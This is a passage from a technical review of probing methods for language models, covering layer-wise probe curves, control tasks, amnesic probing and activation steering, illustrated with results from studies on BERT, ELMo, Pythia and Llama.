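A model's measured accuracy can rise a lot when it is allowed to reason in writing before answering. When Villuri and colleagues let the 0.6B model reason for up to 2,048 tokens, its accuracy rose to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%. In Park and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5 7B answered 91.6% of the GSM8k problems correctly in free-form answers, while the knowledge probe scored 50.3% on the multiple-choice version. The formats differ and reasoning adds computation, but these results still count against any claim that the model can't express the answers.

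A study can also avoid the problem of labels by using none for either the probe or the baseline. If a direction found without labels had a higher K than P(True), supervision couldn't be the reason. Maiya and colleagues got the opposite result from Tillman and Mossing on whether such directions beat the model's output. Running both methods on the questions from *Inside-Out* would show how much of the 40% gap remains without labels.

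## Comparing one layer with another

Comparing a middle-layer probe with a final-layer probe covers only two layers, while a layer curve can cover all of them. To draw one, the experimenter trains the same kind of probe at every layer, on the same examples and at the same token position, and plots the held-out score against the layer number. If the plot compares models with different numbers of layers, the horizontal axis can show relative depth, from 0% at the bottom to 100% at the last layer. The plot should include layer 0 and separate curves for the untrained network and the control task, since their scores can also vary by layer.

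Every point on the curve comes from a probe trained on the same labels, so supervision can't explain a difference between two layers, though several other things could.

### Why curves often peak in the middle

The information a limited probe can use may grow with depth, even though the total information can't. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, applied this idea to layer curves, using a speech model with 24 layers. They cut recordings into single words, averaged each layer's vectors over each word, and trained probes to identify the word from a set of 76. They estimated the information in each layer as H(Y) minus the probe's loss.

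With a linear probe, the estimate was highest in the middle layers. Fine-tuning all the layers above the probed one in effect makes them part of the probe. This gave higher estimates at every layer, though they dropped steeply near the top, where few layers were left to fine-tune. The linear probe had therefore missed some information. A falling curve from a linear probe doesn't show that the network has discarded a property, and a second curve from a stronger probe is a good way to check.

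Later layers can also move information to the position that a probe reads, so some curves may rise for that reason alone. An average can gain information too, because the average at layer 10 depends on every vector at layer 9, not just on their average. Their theoretical argument doesn't account for this.

Accuracy can also hide differences between layers. If a probe with two classes always gives the correct class a logit at least d higher than the other, its cross-entropy is at most

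ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ) < e⁻ᵈ

So the loss can keep falling after accuracy has reached 100%. Choi and colleagues propose this margin d as a measure of how good a representation is. But multiplying all the probe's weights by ten also multiplies d by ten, so margins are comparable across layers only if the activations are on the same scale and the weights have the same limit. The simplest option is to plot the loss next to the accuracy.

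### Which ELMo layer is better at parts of speech?

Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers of ELMo with an untrained LSTM that reads ELMo's word vectors. The table gives their results for a linear part-of-speech probe. Subtracting selectivity from real accuracy gives the control accuracies.

| Representation | Real task | Selectivity | Control task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 75.7 |
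| ELMo, layer one | 97.2 | 26.0 | 71.2 |
| ELMo, layer two | 96.6 | 31.4 | 65.2 |

Layer one has higher real accuracy, but layer two has higher selectivity. From layer one to layer two, real accuracy falls by 0.6 points and control accuracy falls by 6.0, so selectivity rises by 5.4 points only because the probe gets worse at the control task.

Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from layer one, which is closer to the word vectors, and that the probe uses word identity to predict the tag. If so, layer one's higher accuracy wouldn't mean that it represents parts of speech better. The conditional-probing results for ELMo partly support this, since layer one's lead shrank, but didn't disappear, when the probe also received the word vectors.

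The fall in control accuracy shows that a linear probe has more trouble telling words apart in layer two, but doesn't by itself show that layer two contains more grammar. If a representation replaced every word with its most common tag and discarded everything else, a probe on it would score 89.9% on the real task, like Zhang and Bowman's lookup table. On the control task, the probe could give only one answer for all the words that share a usual tag, so it would get most nouns and verbs wrong. Its selectivity would exceed layer two's if its control accuracy was below 58.5%, which seems very likely, even though the representation ignores context completely.

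The comparison with the untrained network is more informative. Layer two is only 0.3 points more accurate, but its control accuracy is 10.5 points lower, so the probe seems to need less information about individual words. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe must rely on something the network learned in training. That is plausible, though layer two may only have learned to group words that usually have the same tag, rather than to work out each word's tag from context.

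The two measures don't disagree on every task. Hewitt and Liang write that layer two is more selective with all their probes, but their table shows that for dependency edges the bilinear probe is slightly more selective on layer one, at 6.7 points to 6.2. Its accuracy is also higher on that layer, at 89.7% to 84.5%. A study that compares layers should report real and control accuracy separately, because selectivity alone doesn't show which of them changed.

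### Inflection and word identity in 25 models

ELMo has only two layers above its word vectors, but *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) plots full layer-by-layer curves for 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. Its probes predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. Li and Subramani used a linear probe and one with a 64-unit hidden layer, and read the last token of each word. They also ran Hewitt and Liang's control task.

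These are the linear probe's results in percent for Pythia-6.9B, a model from 2023, on English text:

| Relative depth | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection: accuracy | 94.2 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| Inflection: control accuracy | 92.5 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 46.9 |
| Inflection: selectivity | 1.7 | 34.7 | 41.6 | 45.7 | 48.4 |
| Lexeme: accuracy | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
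| Lexeme: selectivity | −0.2 | 11.7 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 14.1 |

The ELMo pattern reappears here. Between 25% and 100% depth, accuracy on inflection falls by 2.9 points, but selectivity rises by 13.7 because control accuracy falls by 16.6. Llama 3 8B is an exception, with slightly higher selectivity at 25% depth (51.6 points) than at the last layer (49.7).

Li and Subramani conclude that inflection stays easy to decode throughout a model, while word identity becomes harder to extract with depth. The inflection curve starts high and stays nearly flat, which mostly means that the property was in the words from the start. "Walked" is a past form in almost any sentence, so a probe that recognizes the word can label it correctly without any information added by the layers. At 0% depth, the probe also gave the correct random label for 92.5% of the test words, so most of these words must have occurred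 in its training data. It could have reached much of its 94.2% accuracy on inflection by memorizing each word's usual inflection.

The layers still reduce the error rate, from 5.8% to 1.8% by 25% depth. This reduction of about 70% is hard to see on an accuracy plot. Many of the remaining cases are probably ambiguous words, for which the probe needs context. A plot of errors, or of accuracy on ambiguous words only, would show the reduction more clearly.

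The low selectivity for lexemes is harder to interpret, because a word's form nearly determines its lexeme. The real task, like the control task, therefore mostly requires the probe to recognize words and remember a label for each. In Chinese, where words have very few inflected forms, the two tasks are almost the same, and the linear probe's selectivity is within 0.3 points of zero at the depths with reported values. In Russian, where many forms share a lexeme, its selectivity reaches 22 points. Li and Subramani take the low selectivity as a sign that the high accuracy comes from surface correlations, but selectivity here seems to reflect the language's grammar at least as much as the model's representations.

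Some features of the curves probably come from the choice of token. For Russian lexemes, the linear probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 31.5% at 0% depth and 89.6% at 25%. In a small model trained only on Russian, the probe's score started at 89.6% and declined. The multilingual model probably splits Russian words into more pieces, and the last piece alone often doesn't identify the word. The steep rise would then come from attention combining the pieces, and would be little evidence of where the model represents meaning.

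Other differences between layers may come from how the probe was trained. In GPT-2 Small, the hidden-layer probe's accuracy on English lexemes dropped from 70.5% at 75% depth to 7.5% at the last layer, while the linear probe's fell only from 61.8% to 53.0%. Since the linear probe could still recover the information at the last layer, the hidden-layer probe most likely failed to train properly on that layer's activations. A sudden jump or drop at one layer is a reason to check the scale of the activations and the training loss before looking for an explanation in the model.

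### Can one number summarize a curve?

To compare many properties, researchers often reduce each curve to a single layer. The simplest choice is the layer with the highest score, but this can be almost arbitrary when the curve is flat. In a 2019 study of BERT by Jawahar and colleagues, verb tense probes at layers 6 and 11 scored within 0.3 points of each other.

Tenney and colleagues used two other summaries in a 2019 study, where they claimed that BERT repeats the steps of a traditional language-processing pipeline, starting with parts of speech, then sentence structure, then meaning. Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined both summaries in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022).

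For the centre of gravity, one probe reads a weighted mixture of all the layers and learns the weights s(ℓ), which add up to one. The summary is the average layer number under these weights:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ)

For the expected layer, the experimenter trains a series of probes, each of which can read one more layer than the last. Δ(ℓ) is the gain in score from adding layer ℓ, and

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

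Neither number has to correspond to a layer where anything particular happens. Suppose that in a 24-layer model, half of the total gain comes from layer 1, and the other half is spread evenly over all 24 layers. The expected layer is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 12.5 = 6.75, although layers 6 and 7 contribute no more than layers 20 and 21. Adding a layer can also lower the score, because the probe overfits more, and the expected layer can then fall outside the model's range of layers. With a gain of 5 points at layer 1, a loss of 3 at layer 2 and no change after that, it is (5 − 6) / 2 = −0.5.

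The centre of gravity has a different weakness. If two layers contain the same information, the probe can divide the weight between them in any way without changing its predictions much.

Niu and colleagues tested how well each summary matched the order of the pipeline across the eight tasks in Tenney and colleagues' study:

| Measure | Correlation with pipeline order | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
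| Centre of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| Concentration of the gains in a few layers | −0.869 | 0.005 |

The expected layer follows the pipeline closely, but so does the third measure, which depends only on how unevenly the gains are distributed across layers, not on where they occur. For all eight tasks, the largest gain came in the first four layers, and for six of them it came in the first layer. So tasks late in the pipeline may have a high expected layer because their gains are more spread out, as in the 6.75 example. Niu and colleagues call the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive at best, which seems right.

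They reached a similar result for Jawahar and colleagues' ten tasks. When they ordered the tasks by best layer, the ranking correlated moderately with the sequence surface, syntax, meaning (Kendall's τ = 0.596). Without the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content, the correlation fell to 0.269. The curves are evidence that surface features differ from the rest, but they give little evidence of an order between syntax and meaning.

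Niu and colleagues also built a probe that computes its layer weights separately for each sentence. The layer with the most weight varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers depending on the task. For detecting swapped words, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one random seed and 0.78 with another. An average layer number reported without a measure of spread doesn't show this variation.

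### Letter counts that don't reach the output

In the recent letter-counting study by Datta and colleagues, a middle layer and the output clearly differed. The probes described earlier were mostly over 80% accurate, but the models' own answers were close to the 33% accuracy expected from guessing on 10,000 prompts, with equal numbers of ones, twos and threes as correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", and Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers about evenly.

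Part of the gap between probe accuracy and output accuracy arises between token positions. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was above 80% at the end of the word but always below 80% at the end of the prompt. The model produces its answer at the end of the prompt, so only that curve is comparable with the output. The probes were also trained on labels, and their classes included zero and sometimes counts above three, so probe and output accuracy have different chance levels.

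Datta and colleagues argue that the last layers actively suppress the correct answer. They applied the logit lens at each layer and measured the gap

P(the answer the model finally gave) − P(the correct answer)

The gap widened sharply at the final layer, by about 30 percentage points in Qwen and 7 in Llama. However, these figures are averages over roughly 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. On such prompts the gap must be positive at the last layer, because the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. The gap will be close to zero at any layer where the lens gives no digit much probability, whatever the layer contains. So it would widen towards the end even if no layer lowered the probability of the correct answer.

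Qwen's constant "1" suggests a simpler description, in which the last layers add a preference for "1" regardless of the word. This preference would help on words where the letter occurs once. To distinguish it from suppression, one could plot the margin between "2" and "1" at each layer for all prompts, whether answered correctly or not, and calculate the margin's AUC for telling words with two occurrences from words with one. If the AUC stays high up to the last layer while the average margin shifts towards "1", the count has reached the output and only the threshold is wrong. If the AUC falls in the last layers, they lose information that the output needs.

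### Choosing a layer without inflating its score

Many studies report the best layer's score on the test data. This overstates the accuracy, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by chance. Suppose all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 200 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points. The highest of 32 independent scores is on average 2.07 standard errors above the true value, so the best layer would score almost 86%.

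Scores from different layers aren't independent, since neighbouring layers tend to get the same examples wrong. If every pair of layers has a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is

2.07 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9 the inflation is 1.9 points, still about as large as many reported differences between layers. The model's output score is usually not inflated this way, because there is only one last layer. The inflation therefore widens any gap between the probe and the output.

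The remedy is to treat the layer as a setting of the probe and choose it within each training fold:

1. Divide the data into five folds and set one aside for testing.
2. Choose the layer and the penalty by cross-validation within the other four.
3. Retrain the probe at the chosen layer on all four folds, and score it once on the test fold.
4. Repeat with each fold as the test fold, average the five scores, and list the five chosen layers.

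The average score across folds is a fair estimate for the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. If the layers selected in the five folds are 9, 11, 14, 15 and 22, the score may be reliable, but the results don't justify claiming that the property is at layer 14. The full curve is still worth plotting, as long as the main reported score doesn't come from its peak.

Related items have to stay in one fold, both in the outer split and in the cross-validation inside it. A group might be all occurrences of a word, all prompts from a template or all statements about a city. Splitting a group between training and test data distorts the shape of a layer curve as well as its height. A probe can memorize words most easily in the early layers, so repeated words raise the early scores more than the late ones. The difference can be large, as in Pythia, where control accuracy falls from 92.5%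 to 46.9%. Holding out whole word forms, as Datta and colleagues did, removes this advantage for the early layers.

Confidence intervals should also respect the groups. With m items per group and a correlation of r between the results for items in the same group, the variance of the accuracy grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)r

For 1,000 test items in 50 groups of 20, with r = 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so the items are as informative as about 208 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, the 95% interval widens from ±2.5 to ±5.4 points. A bootstrap accounts for this grouping if it draws whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. To compare two layers, one can calculate the difference between their scores in each resample and use the middle 95% of these differences as the interval. This is more precise than checking whether two separate intervals overlap,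 because both layers are tested on the same hard items. With only a handful of groups, the interval will usually be too narrow.

The experimenter should fix the token position before testing and use the same one at every layer. If they try several positions, they should choose among them in step 2, along with the layer. The bootstrap keeps the trained probes fixed, so it doesn't measure variation between training runs. A ridge regression solved exactly, like Li and Subramani's linear probe, gives the same weights every time, but the weights of a probe with a hidden layer depend on the random seed. Repeating the procedure with several seeds and random divisions into folds shows whether the ranking of the layers is stable. The study should report the average and spread of these runs, not only the best run.

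## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can beat fair baselines at a well-chosen layer even if the network doesn't use what the probe finds. In Potts's toy network, a probe perfectly recovered a sum from a unit that the output ignored. Probe scores, floors and control tasks can't be used to tell whether the network uses the information, because they stay the same when the layers above the probed one are replaced. The whole model's score may change, but a correct answer doesn't show how the network arrived at it.

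In an extreme example from *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe told two tasks apart with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, because the tasks used different words. The causal effect, however, centred on layer 5. To learn whether a model uses what a probe finds, the experimenter has to change the model's training data or activations.

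### Training a model that doesn't need the property

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built control datasets, in which a property has the same value in every example. The property then can't help the model choose between labels, so the model doesn't need to represent it to do the task.

Their task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in a standard dataset, they made a control dataset of the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. They made two more in the same way, one for singular subjects and one for singular objects. They then trained sentence encoders on each control dataset, and others on equally large samples of the standard dataset. They probed all the encoders on sentences with both values of the property.

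The table gives probe accuracies in percent for an LSTM encoder that averages its states. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors: control data | Pretrained word vectors: ordinary data | Random initial word vectors: control data | Random initial word vectors: ordinary data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tense | 82.8 | 82.9 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Subject number | 78.8 | 79.5 | 69.1 | 68.5 |
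| Object number | 75.5 | 76.1 | 63.8 | 63.9 |

Probe accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property could help with the task. Much of the accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors, but the probes stayed above chance without them. Probing an untrained encoder would show how much of the remaining accuracy requires training.

These results show that a probe can decode a property even when the task never required it. They don't show that the encoders trained on ordinary data ignored tense, because those encoders could have used it and produced the same probe scores. The control data also probably still contained some sentences in other tenses, because the automatic rules for tense matched an existing set of labels for only 89% of sentences.

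Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task, which avoids labelling errors. A model reads two strings of letters and decides whether they start with the same letter. The first letter is always "a" or "b". They inserted a "c", which is irrelevant to the task, into half of the strings at random. The probe detected the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in smaller encoders, which did the task equally well. Larger representations can apparently hold information that the task doesn't need. A high probe score for a simple property of the input is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, especially in current models with thousands of activations per token.

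### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing a property from BERT's activations and measuring the effect on its word predictions. They removed it by iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the representations.
2. Remove the direction that the probe reads. For a single weight vector w, the new representation is h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w. Now w·h′ = 0 for every example, so this probe can't tell any two examples apart. With several classes, this step removes up to one direction per class.
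3. Train a new probe on the changed representations, and remove the directions it finds.
4. Repeat until a new probe is at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Run the rest of the network on the changed representations and compare its output with the original output.

Removing many directions from a representation damages it, whatever those directions encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions. If removing random directions does as much damage as removing the ones the probe found, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property.

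The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, where each vector has 768 numbers. Word accuracy is the percentage of words that BERT predicts correctly, which is about 94% without any removal. In this experiment, the input included the word to be predicted.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
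| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did not lower the model's accuracy. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered the model's accuracy by 28 points more than removing random directions did. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative because only 30 of the 768 directions were left. Removing random directions alone lowered accuracy by 82 points, and removing the information about grammatical relations lowered it by just five more.

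Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, which is how BERT was trained. Removing information about the 12 tags lowered word accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% for random removal. The loss was mainly on grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. For grammatical relations, word accuracy was 4.67% after both kinds of removal, so this comparison gives no evidence that BERT uses them.

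They also report that probe accuracy didn't correlate with the damage from removal (rank correlation 0.085). But they tested only six properties and removed a different number of directions for each, so this can't rule out a substantial relationship. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a high probe score doesn't imply that the model uses the property.

### Removing fewer directions

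INLP may need hundreds of directions because each probe finds only part of the information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the BERT experiments with methods that remove at most one direction per class. Mean projection uses

wᵢ = (mean of class i) − (mean of all other classes)

They compared it with INLP on word accuracy, again starting from 94.1%:

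| Property | INLP: random | INLP: property | Mean projection: random | Mean projection: property |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 4.7 | 8.7 | 94.0 | 79.5 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 4.9 | 14.6 | 93.9 | 65.4 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 90.2 | 73.0 | 94.1 | 86.9 |

INLP failed its control on two of the three properties, where removing random directions did more damage than removing the ones INLP chose. Mean projection passed on all three. Probes trained after mean projection scored close to or below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, so it removed the information with far fewer directions than INLP. LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear probe could use, also passed on all three.

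The rerun supports the claim that BERT's word predictions depend on part of speech, but suggests a smaller effect. Removing the 45 tags caused a 29-point drop with mean projection and an 80-point drop with INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection because it is simple and fast. Mean projection is sensitive to outliers, which can shift the class means.

### Correcting verb agreement in an LSTM

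An experimenter can also change a property's value instead of removing it. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, did this in an LSTM language model that had to choose between singular and plural verbs. They trained linear probes to predict the verb's number from the LSTM's activations. After the model had read the subject, they moved its activations a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error. For a logistic probe with weights w, the step is

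h′ = h + η(y − p)w

Here y is the correct label (0 or 1), p is the probe's predicted probability of label 1, and the step size η was 0.5.

Before the edit, the model slightly preferred "suggest" to the correct "suggests" after "An official estimate issued in 2003" (log-probabilities of −5.70 and −5.75). After the edit, "suggest" fell to −6.44 while "suggests" was almost unchanged at −5.69, so the model preferred the correct form.

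Over the whole test, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The first gain is only about 3 of 41 sentences, and the second is about 18 of 369.

Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that their probes found features the LSTM uses. This is supported by the effect of the edit, which persisted as the model processed later words and appeared in parts of the LSTM they hadn't edited. But the edit used the correct label, so the higher accuracy isn't evidence that the model had already encoded the right number. They report no control with random edits of the same size. Editing towards the wrong number would be an even better control, because it should lower accuracy.

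Belinkov contrasts this conclusion with that of Elazar and colleagues, who found that probes don't always identify features the model uses. The two conclusions are compatible, because one probe can find a feature that a network uses for verb agreement while another finds phrase boundaries that BERT's last layer doesn't need.

### Does ease of extraction predict what a model relies on?

Researchers can also connect probes with behaviour without editing activations. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether models tend to rely on features that are easy to extract. They fine-tuned models to recognize grammatical sentences, using data in which a shortcut often gave the right answer. For example, the real rule might be that the verb agrees with its subject, while the shortcut might be that the noun just before the verb is singular.

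They varied the share of counterexamples, ungrammatical sentences that fit the shortcut, from 0% to 50% of the training data. For each of 20 pairs of rule and shortcut, they recorded the smallest share at which the model followed the rule almost perfectly. They compared it with the ratio

codelength of the shortcut / codelength of the rule

A high ratio means that the rule is relatively easy to extract. The codelengths came from the online coding method of Voita and Titov. The models tended to need fewer counterexamples when the rule was easier to extract. The rank correlation between the ratio and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

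This is better evidence of a link than the weak correlations across 32 models described earlier, because it compares features that compete within one model. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish causation. They also measured codelength without freezing the models, so their measurements reflect how easily a model can learn a feature through fine-tuning, which may differ from how well a probe reads it from frozen activations.

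How easily a probe can extract information from a layer can be a poor guide to how much the model relies on that layer. Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, gave some of BERT's layers random weights and then fine-tuned the entire model on one of three tasks. Probes for these tasks scored near chance on the first six layers, but keeping those layers and randomizing the rest gave much higher accuracy than randomizing every layer. The early layers presumably provide something that later layers need, as the first layer of the XOR network does.

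With only 500 training examples, the benefit of keeping each layer followed the probe scores more closely. In all these experiments, fine-tuning could change how the model uses its layers, so the results measure how useful the layers are as a starting point, not what the original BERT uses.

### Correlated features and incomplete removal

The methods that edit activations have problems that a random-direction control can't detect. Suppose two coordinates of a representation, s and t, each equal 1 or −1. The first gives whether the subject is singular or plural, and the second gives some other feature. Singular and plural subjects are equally common, s and t agree in 90% of sentences, and the output depends only on t.

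The average representation is (1, 0.8) for one number and (−1, −0.8) for the other, so mean projection removes the direction (1, 0.8). When s and t are both 1, this reduces t from 1 to 0.12. The output may get much worse even though the network never uses s. Removing a random direction from a large representation would do little damage, so we would wrongly conclude from the comparison that the network uses number.

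Elazar and colleagues also ran a control that gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output. It would fail to detect this problem too, because s predicts t in 90% of cases, so a retrained output could recover most of the lost accuracy. A better removal method can't help either, because t alone predicts the subject's number with 90% accuracy, so any method that makes number undecodable has to change t. Balancing the data so that s and t agree only half the time fixes this. The two averages then differ only in s, and mean projection leaves t unchanged.

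Removal can also be incomplete. If an activation is 0 for singular subjects and equally often −1 or 1 for plural ones, its average is 0 in both classes. A linear probe then finds nothing to remove, but the next layer can still tell singular from plural by the absolute value.

Later layers can also compensate for a removal. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers after it were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. If a removal has little effect on the output, later layers may therefore have rebuilt the property from nonlinear traces or from neighbouring words. The experimenter should probe the later layers after every removal and, if the property has returned, remove it there too.

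### Measuring the side effects of an edit

An edit may move activations outside their normal range, and the network may then behave strangely whatever the direction encodes. One precaution is to set the removed coordinate to its average instead of zero. For a direction d of length 1 and an average representation μ, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

When researchers steer a model by adding a direction instead of removing one, the control is a random direction of the same length. A random direction can also change the output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one lowered the share of one type of story event by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 points at twice that strength. At the lower strength, steering along the probe's direction put the share 23.7 points above the random result, and steering the opposite way put it 17.8 points below. These effects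 are large and have the expected signs, though the study used only one random direction. A study should also report the unsteered result, because an effect measured only against a random direction may partly reflect the damage that direction does.

Side effects on other properties are measurable too. An edit is complete if it fully changes the intended property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) measures selectivity with a separate probe for another property:

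selectivity = 1 − d / m

Here d is how far the edit moves that probe's probabilities, and m is the largest move possible. If the probability of a past-tense verb falls from 0.9 to 0.6, then d = 0.3, m = 0.9 and selectivity is 0.67. The paper combines the two measures by their harmonic mean, so an edit must do well on both to get a high score. With a completeness of 0.9, the combined score would be 0.77.

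*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity in every method it tested. Changing a property to another value was more reliable than removing it. These scores measure only what the chosen probes can detect, so an edit may still affect features that nobody measured.

### Steering tool use in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared a probe's direction with several alternatives for making Llama-3.1-70B use a tool less often. The directions came from layer 45 and were based on the difference between activations at code headings and at reasoning headings. All had the same length when added to the activations.

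| Direction | Average tool use |
| --- | --- |
| Difference between the class means | 0.235 |
| Linear probe | 1.235 |
| Random | 1.680 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 1.755 |

The probe separated the two kinds of headings perfectly (AUC 1.000). Its direction reduced tool use by 26% compared with the random direction, while the difference between the means reduced it by 86%. A control probe fitted the same way to shuffled labels did no better than the random direction, so the fitting procedure alone can't account for the real probe's effect.

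A perfect classifier can be a weak steering direction because it may use some activations only to cancel noise. Suppose x₁ is the property plus noise, and x₂ is the same noise. The probe x₁ − x₂ recovers the property exactly, but the class means differ only in x₁. Moving the activations by length 1 raises x₁ by 0.71 along the probe's direction and by 1 along the mean difference. The mean difference steers better if later layers use only x₁, but the probe's direction steers better if they use x₁ − x₂.

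Other recent steering results vary. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), steering Llama-3.1-8B along the direction that best separated conflicting instructions worked poorly and caused refusals and repetition, but the average of four probes worked well in most cases. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered a model on 617 held-out questions and found a statistically significant effect only for the learned direction. A random direction and one perpendicular to the learned direction each changed the result by less than a point.

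### What success and failure support

If removing a property harms the model's performance, that supports the claim that the model normally relies on something the edit removed. The evidence is stronger if removing a random direction does much less damage, the data is balanced for correlated features, and unrelated abilities survive. Successful steering supports a different claim, that later layers respond when an edit pushes activations along the direction. Those layers may hardly use the direction on ordinary inputs, where activations vary less. A study that claims the model normally uses the direction should therefore include removal or realistic changes of value, such as replacing a singular subject's coordinate with one from a plural subject.

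Neither result shows that the network represents the property exactly as the researcher defined it, because a correlated feature can produce the same effect.

A failed steering test is harder to interpret than a successful one. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), seven ways of choosing a steering direction produced no consistent change in task success, but the evaluations were small. One used 12 held-out tasks, where a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so even a large effect could go unnoticed. The direction may also have been wrong, or the edit too weak.

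If removing a property has no effect on the output, this supports the claim that the output doesn't depend on the property at that layer, provided that the property can't be decoded from later layers, even by nonlinear probes, and the test is large enough to detect a meaningful effect. It also helps to run a positive control, which applies the same procedure to a property the model is known to need. In the BERT experiments, the control was part of speech. Removing it damaged word prediction, while removing phrase boundaries didn't, so the lack of an effect for phrase boundaries is unlikely to come from a test that can't detect use. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since removing them from the middle layers did the most damage when the target word was hidden.
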